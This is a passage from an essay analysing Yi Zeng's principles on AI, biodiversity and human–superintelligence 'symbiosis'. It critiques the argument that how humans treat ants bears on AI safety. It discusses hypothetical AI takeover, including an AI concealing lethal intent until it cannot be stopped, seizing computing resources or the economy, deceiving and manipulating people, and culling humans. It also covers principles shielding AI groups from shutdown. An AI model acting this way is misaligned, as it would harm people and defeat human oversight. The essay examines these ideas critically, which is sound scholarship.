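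Korecki's main argument is that because AI should not harm humans, it should not harm the biosphere either. He reasons that harming the biosphere harms humans, just as damage to a body eventually harms its organs. He acknowledges that this argument starts from human interests, and regards that as a strength because more people will accept it.

But the second step is too strong. People depend on the oxygen and water cycles, but they would not notice the loss of many small species. The argument therefore justifies protecting only the parts of nature that humans need, and the rest gets no more protection than it would under a prudent human-centred view. Korecki's second argument would justify protecting the unnoticed species, but it assumes that the biosphere has moral rights of its own, which is the claim that most needs proving.

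His measure of harm is also doubtful. He suggests that harm could simply be a fall in the number of living beings an ecosystem can support. By that measure, letting fertiliser run into a clear lake and fill it with algae might count as an improvement.

Korecki thinks people understand ecosystems too poorly to optimise them, since helping one species can hurt another, and that they should use AI to study nature before using it to manage nature. He also doubts that optimising industrial farming or logging would help in the long run, even when it looks green. Zeng's climate principles recommend a lot of this kind of optimisation. In the possum case, Korecki's definition of harm would favour the cull if the forest could not recover without it, but his doubts about managing ecosystems would make him wary of leaving the cull to an AI system.

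### Who has taken up the principles

Neither document is binding. The climate principles list 11 partners, including the Technical University of Munich's AI ethics institute, Singapore Management University's centre for AI governance, the Centre for AI Research in South Africa and a UN Development Programme laboratory in Chengdu. The list is less broad than it looks because Zeng led two of the partners, was chief scientist of a third, and worked at the institute that housed a fourth.

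Tsinghua University's copy of the *Principles on Artificial Intelligence for Biodiversity Conservation* (2022) lists nine partners. The most notable is the Beijing office of World Animal Protection, an animal welfare charity, which may explain why a document about species and habitats also covers welfare. In *Seen but overlooked*, Giersberg (2026) argues that discussions of AI ethics need people who can represent animals' interests, and suggests animal organisations among others. Zeng's centre already had such a partner in 2022. But neither list includes an AI company or a national government, though they would have to carry out most of the principles.

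Later writers seem to have paid little attention to the biodiversity principles. Coghlan and colleagues, writing specifically about animals in AI guidelines, cite the centre's principles on AI for children but not those on biodiversity. If specialists overlook these principles, few developers are likely to know them.

Guidance on AI in conservation has developed separately. *Biodiversity and Artificial Intelligence*, published in 2025 by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, reposts a report dated November 2022 by experts at the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental initiative. A disclaimer says the views are the authors' own. The experts partly share Zeng's ambition, because they want AI to support new models of development and not entrench business as usual.

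The July 2026 preprint *Principles for navigating responsible use of AI for conservation* proposed seven principles, building on a 2021 framework for surveillance technology in conservation. Like Zeng's work, it addresses transparency, accountability and AI's environmental footprint. But its principles are about the consent, privacy, rights and data of the people whom conservation affects, and none is about the suffering of the animals that conservationists track, trap or kill.

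Europe has come closest to officially adopting Zeng's concern for animals. Coghlan and colleagues report that the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI lists risks to "non-human welfare" as an example of what companies should consider when assessing systemic risks. The code is voluntary, but it is meant to help companies comply with a binding law, the AI Act. The drafters included the phrase because people argued for it, with support from the Commission's 2019 ethics guidelines. Voluntary principles can therefore influence regulation if someone brings them to the people who write it. Zeng's centre asked legislatures to regulate AI's harm to animal welfare, but China's legislators would have less existing law to build on, because the country has long lacked a general national law against cruelty to animals.

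## From the treatment of ants to the safety of superintelligence

Zeng has a more self-interested reason for people to treat other species well. He thinks it affects whether a superintelligence would live in harmony with humans. He put the argument most memorably in his November 2025 lecture on AI governance. Going by Yenching Academy's summary, it runs roughly like this:

1. AI models asked about humans and ants usually list uses for ants, such as medicine, jam and animal feed.
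2. This answer reflects a human habit of dividing the world into users and things to use, and ranking the users higher.
3. A superintelligence could stand to humans as humans stand to ants.
4. People who fear what it might do to them should therefore ask whether they protect ants.

The chatbot's answer is weak evidence, because it rests on Zeng's own report and a differently worded question might get a different answer. But Zeng hardly needs it, since most people will poison an ants' nest in the kitchen without hesitation, and did so long before chatbots existed.

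The last step is difficult because humans will make the superintelligence, whereas ants had no part in making humans. Zeng accepts this difference. In *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society*, Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom's remark that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas. They reply that gorillas have no effective way to shape human behaviour, while humans have a chance to shape a superintelligence. If so, the obvious way to stay safe is to build the superintelligence well, and Zeng has to explain why the treatment of ants matters too.

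He had hinted at an answer in July 2023, when he briefed the UN Security Council at its first debate on AI. According to the record of the *9381st meeting* (2023), he said that humans had not given superintelligence "any practical reasons why it should protect humankind", and that finding a solution might take decades. His group's preliminary research suggested that people may need to change how they treat each other, other species and the environment. He didn't explain how this change would give a superintelligence a reason to protect humans.

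### The 2023 principles on symbiosis

Zeng, Enmeng Lu and Kang Sun included the same idea when they drafted the *Principles on Symbiosis for Natural Life and Living AI*, published by the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance. They write that if humans can't live in harmony with existing life, new and more intelligent kinds of life will be less likely to live in harmony with humans. They don't say how much less likely, or why.

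The drafters imagine a "sustainable symbiotic society" with at least nine forms of life. Humans, other animals and plants already exist. The drafters add humans with augmented intelligence (for example, through brain implants), digital copies of human minds, artificial animals and artificial plants. The last two are artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match humans in every cognitive function, and superintelligence. Today's AI isn't included because they consider it a lifeless tool. They state that AGI and superintelligence "have life" but give no test for telling a living AI from a lifeless one that behaves the same way.

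The drafters want AGI and superintelligence to match or surpass humans in empathy and altruism, respect privacy and obey the law. As in Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, these AIs must not harm humans or stand by while humans come to harm. They may protect their own existence if doing so endangers no other intelligent being, unless they break the law and a legal decision goes against them.

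Humans, for their part, must respect life, check the AI they create and write new laws for a society with new kinds of members. They must also follow a version of the golden rule and not do to other kinds of life what they don't want other kinds of life to do to them. Both sides must respect each other's autonomy, build trust and protect the natural world together. The more intelligent side has to work harder at making itself understood.

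Under this arrangement, humans (natural, augmented or digital), AGI and superintelligence would write the laws together, and nobody would represent ants or other ordinary animals. The drafters also let humans continue the "humane and sustainable exploitation" of animals and plants. Elsewhere they tell AGI and superintelligence to follow human morality as far as possible and to treat other life forms according to similar principles. A superintelligence that followed both passages could conclude that it may exploit humans, provided it does so humanely and sustainably.

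The golden rule would forbid this. But few people would agree to be farmed, however humanely, so the rule read literally would also forbid them to farm animals. To keep both the rule and the exploitation of animals, the drafters would have to explain why animals are an exception, and a superintelligence might use the same reasoning to make an exception of humans.

### When humans may threaten AI groups

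The drafters give advanced AI much firmer protection than they give animals. They say humans should not, for their own benefit, challenge the survival of AGI and superintelligence as groups unless the existence of these groups poses "an extreme existential risk" to humans.

The underlying idea is sensible, because an AI that expects humans to wipe out its kind whenever it suits them has a reason to strike first, and a credible promise of safety might remove that reason. But the promise would work only on an AI that cares about the survival of its kind and trusts humans to keep their word.

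The exception is also worryingly narrow. Suppose superintelligent AI systems took control of the economy and ran it well, leaving people comfortable but powerless. Humanity would survive, so on a literal reading people would have to leave these systems alone. If the systems did intend to kill everyone, they would presumably hide this until nobody could stop them. Because the exception applies only when the danger is extreme, it may not let people act until it is too late.

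The near-ban covers groups, so humans could still shut down one dangerous system among many. But if only one superintelligence existed, shutting it down would end the whole group. People would still be free not to create living AI, and the safest time to make that choice would be before creating it.

### Would an AI copy how humans treat ants?

Zeng may mean that AI learns from human example. He and his co-authors come close to saying this in their 2025 paper, where they write that the quality of the data people provide, how people coexist with nature, and how they interact with AI will "fundamentally determine" how a future superintelligence perceives and treats humanity.

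This has some basis, because AI models learn from human writing, and a model trained mostly on text about ants as pests may well pick up that attitude. But its training data will also include Jain scriptures and campaigns against factory farming, and developers then train it further towards the behaviour they want. A model can learn how people treat ants without treating people that way, just as it can learn about murder without becoming murderous.

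Zeng and colleagues cite no evidence that coexistence with nature has this effect. Researchers could look for some by training two models on texts that differ only in how people treat animals and comparing how the models treat weaker agents. If the models did differ, that would be a good reason to choose training texts carefully, but a developer could do that without protecting any real animals.

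The paper's own goal also counts against the idea. Zeng and colleagues want a superintelligence that learns morality from human societies while "consciously discarding human biases and selfishness". An AI that can do this doesn't have to copy how people treat ants. If it can't, treating ants better might help a little, but the AI could still learn selfishness from many other things people do.

Some dangerous AIs wouldn't be copying human behaviour. In the questions after his lecture, Zeng imagined telling an AI to finish a complex calculation whatever the consequences. It might eliminate humans to monopolise computing resources. Such an AI would do this even if people had always been kind to ants.

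In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, an online supplement to their book on the dangers of superintelligence, Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence built soon would probably show this kind of indifference. They argue that most possible minds don't value a diverse universe of other minds, and that an AI with such a mind would probably take resources until nothing was left for anyone else. They care about the welfare of any mind, including one that runs on a computer, so they aren't defending human supremacy. But they don't expect a superintelligence to share this concern unless people learn how to build it that way. If they are right, treating animals well is good but provides almost no protection from AI.

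### Do humans have the right to ask for mercy?

The lecture can also be heard as a moral challenge. How can people who crush ants for convenience complain if something stronger crushes them?

This is a good argument as a demand for consistency. Someone who thinks that greater power and intelligence never justify harming the weak should also think so when humans are the stronger party. They could reply that humans have plans, friendships and moral responsibilities that ants lack. But a superintelligence might have abilities that humans lack just as completely, and could make the same kind of reply.

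Even if humans treat animals badly, it doesn't follow that humans would deserve bad treatment themselves. A thief whose home is burgled has still been wronged. Small children aren't responsible for slaughterhouses, and some adults have spent their lives protecting animals, so a superintelligence that punished all humans for what some had done would be unjust.

The challenge also has little to do with safety. Human hypocrisy won't matter to an AI that doesn't care about morality, and an AI that does care should see that harming people is wrong even if they are hypocrites. An AI in between might spare only those who had earned it, but Zeng gives no reason to expect one. The moral challenge is therefore a better argument for protecting ants than for expecting a superintelligence to protect humans in return.

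### Rules that both sides could accept

Zeng's later work best fits a third interpretation, that humans and AI need shared rules and humans will have to change to keep them. In the undated slide deck *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI*, Zeng writes that aligning AI with human values is "not enough", and that a symbiotic society needs beneficial humans as well as beneficial AI. He expects adapting to be harder for humans than for AI, because human minds evolve much more slowly than an AI that can modify itself.

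Zeng and colleagues call this mutual adjustment "super co-alignment". They want humans and advanced AI to shape values together, whereas alignment usually means fitting an AI system's goals and conduct to human values. They admit there would be "no guarantee" that AGI and superintelligence will live in harmony with humans, but if both sides agreed on the values, the AI would have good reasons to do so.

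This interpretation makes it clearer why ants matter. The natural rule for protecting humans from a superintelligence is that the strong should spare the weak, and people who refuse to apply that rule to animals would be asking for special treatment. They might get it, though, because an AI could instead accept a rule that it must protect its makers, which would cover humans but not ants.

A more serious problem is that people can only help write rules they understand. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer imagines humans whose purpose is to serve ants as the ants would want. In one story, the humans get satisfaction from killing anteaters near ant colonies, so they breed anteaters on vast farms and release them beside the colonies, where some eat many ants before they die. The ants couldn't have ruled this out in advance, because they have no concept of an anteater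 farm. In other stories, the humans may take only actions that ants can recognise, so they can't treat a fungus that kills colonies. Conitzer finds no wholly satisfactory arrangement.

Zeng's warning assumes a superintelligence as far above humans as humans are above ants, but his solution depends on people negotiating an agreement with it. With a gap that large, people couldn't understand most of what they were agreeing to. If they could follow the negotiations, the gap would be much smaller than the one in his lecture.

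Zeng could answer that humans should settle the rules with AI that is close to their own level, before anything more powerful exists. This is probably his best answer, but a superintelligence would still need a reason to honour an agreement made by its weaker predecessors. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume thought that humans would owe gentle treatment, though not justice, to rational creatures too weak to resist them. A superintelligence might likewise think that justice did not require it to keep its agreement with humans, and their safety would then depend on whether it was gentle.

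Zeng and colleagues also claim that failure on either side will lead to overall failure. This seems too strong, because a well-built AI might look after people who had never learned to treat animals well, just as a good nurse looks after rude patients.

Competition may link the treatment of animals to AI safety in a more modest way, which Zeng doesn't make explicit. It leads companies to crowd hens into cages to save money, and it also gives AI developers a reason to skimp on safety. A society that had learned to restrain the egg companies might be better at restraining the AI developers. But the treatment of animals would then mostly be a sign of how well a society controls its industries, and improving it would make AI safer only if the same laws or habits also applied to AI developers.

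### Building empathy in

In 2023 Zeng and his co-drafters were hopeful about the motives of a superintelligence. They reasoned that it would likely be far more empathetic and altruistic than humans, because it would surpass them in every cognitive function.

This follows too easily from their definition. An AI that beat humans at science, strategy and persuasion but cared about nobody wouldn't count as a superintelligence in their sense, but it would be just as dangerous. An AI could also understand people without caring about them, as con artists do. Zeng and colleagues acknowledged this in 2025, warning that an AI that is good at inferring people's mental states could use the skill to deceive and manipulate them.

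Zeng uses ants to show that a more intelligent species can treat a less intelligent one carelessly, but the example also poses a problem for his argument here. If human intelligence didn't prevent that carelessness, it is hard to see why greater intelligence would make an AI kind.

Zeng's better answer is that developers must build empathy and altruism into AI. He has long thought that today's models lack the foundation for this. In May 2023 he told the Shanghai newspaper *Wenhui Bao* that a model with no concept of "I" can't tell itself from others, and so can't put itself in their place or feel empathy. In the 2025 paper, he and his co-authors propose starting with a sense of self, which includes the AI perceiving its own body and knowing how its actions affect others. The AI would then learn to infer what others think and share their feelings, and from there develop moral intuition and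 finally moral reasoning. They want developers to begin while AI is still controllable, as one teaches a child.

His laboratory has tried to build some of these parts. The slides list a robot that recognises itself in a mirror, a model of robot pain, a model that reproduces the illusion that a rubber hand is one's own, and what Zeng calls "very initial" altruistic behaviour. These experiments suggest that engineers can imitate some parts of empathy in simple systems, but they don't show whether a far more capable AI would keep caring about people when it could gain by not doing so.

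Copying human empathy may also be a mistake. Zeng and colleagues trace morality to the care that mammals give their young, which gradually extended to mates, kin and groups. Empathy that spreads like this tends to weaken with distance, which is roughly why people love their dogs and ignore ants. An AI with the same kind of empathy might care most about other AIs. Zeng asks for more empathy than humans have, but it would also need to extend much further, to beings very unlike the AI.

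Still, this approach addresses the worry that intelligence alone won't make AI kind, since Zeng no longer assumes it will. If it worked, it would also deal with the indifferent AI that wants everyone's computers. But it doesn't repair the argument from ants, because if engineers can build an AI that cares about the weak, it will care about humans whether or not humans cared about ants.

### An AI that sides with the ants

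Making AI care about other species could also endanger humans. If developers built an ecocentric AI, as Zeng's biodiversity principles recommend, it would notice that humans are driving many other species to extinction. It might then decide to cull humans, as rangers cull possums in New Zealand forests to protect native wildlife. An AI with empathy for every creature that can suffer might be no safer, because humans kill tens of billions of farmed animals a year.

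Conitzer also suggests that if there are objective moral truths, a superintelligence might discover them, and people might not like the result. He asks whether humans would accept it if the right thing to do turned out to be letting humanity gradually go extinct and filling the universe with a society of lizards.

Treating nature better would directly make people safer only if the AI cared about ecosystems. Such an AI would have less reason to act against humans who were already restoring them. But people could not realistically reduce their footprint to zero, so they would still depend on the AI giving great weight to human lives.

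Zeng and colleagues propose firm limits to keep humans safe, leave ultimate decisions to people, and expect human oversight to set priorities where values conflict. They hope for a superintelligence that "remains fundamentally human-centric", a surprising phrase from the lead author of those principles. Yet in the same section they argue that there is no logical reason for a superintelligence to keep conventional human values, and that it would be able and willing to improve on them. They don't explain what would make it keep humans at the centre while revising its other values.

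### Safety first, and AGI as a tool

By 2026 Zeng was putting more emphasis on the chance that all this fails. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) excerpts an interview, apparently the one the *People's Daily* had published a month earlier, in which he says people hope superintelligence will be "super-altruistic" and asks what happens if it turns out "super-malevolent". He still wants AI to develop its own empathy and altruism, but he now calls this an ideal vision. He expects the current method of training AI on human feedback to fail for superintelligence, and he thinks even small differences between its goals and human values could be catastrophic. He therefore argues that safety must come first and that it is better to slow down than to rush into something irreversible.

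This case for caution does not involve ants and would be just as strong if people treated animals perfectly. Zeng has supported slowing down since at least 2023, when he signed the open letter calling for a pause of at least six months on AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. He told *Wenhui Bao* that the pause was necessary but that six months would not be enough.

His description of AGI, however, changed. In 2023 he and his co-drafters counted AGI as living, gave it dignity and privacy, and extended to it the near-ban on threatening a group's survival. As late as April 2025, he and his co-authors expected it to ask for rights. In the 2026 interview, he described AGI as an information-processing tool that approaches or reaches human-level intelligence, and called only superintelligence "life-like".

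Zeng may have adopted the common usage, since he was describing what the term "generally refers to". But the difference matters in practice. If a human-level AI is a tool, its owners may copy it, sell it or switch it off as they like. If it is alive, then by Zeng's own principles they owe it respect, and wiping out its kind for their own benefit would be wrong. The first developers to build one will need to know which it is, and Zeng hasn't given them a way to find out.

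He has been more consistent about the danger. In July 2026, according to 观察者网, he said that the risk of AI replacing humans and driving them to extinction has always existed. Chinese official writing has since moved somewhat closer to his view. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that in November the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that AI could threaten human survival but did not call for slowing down.
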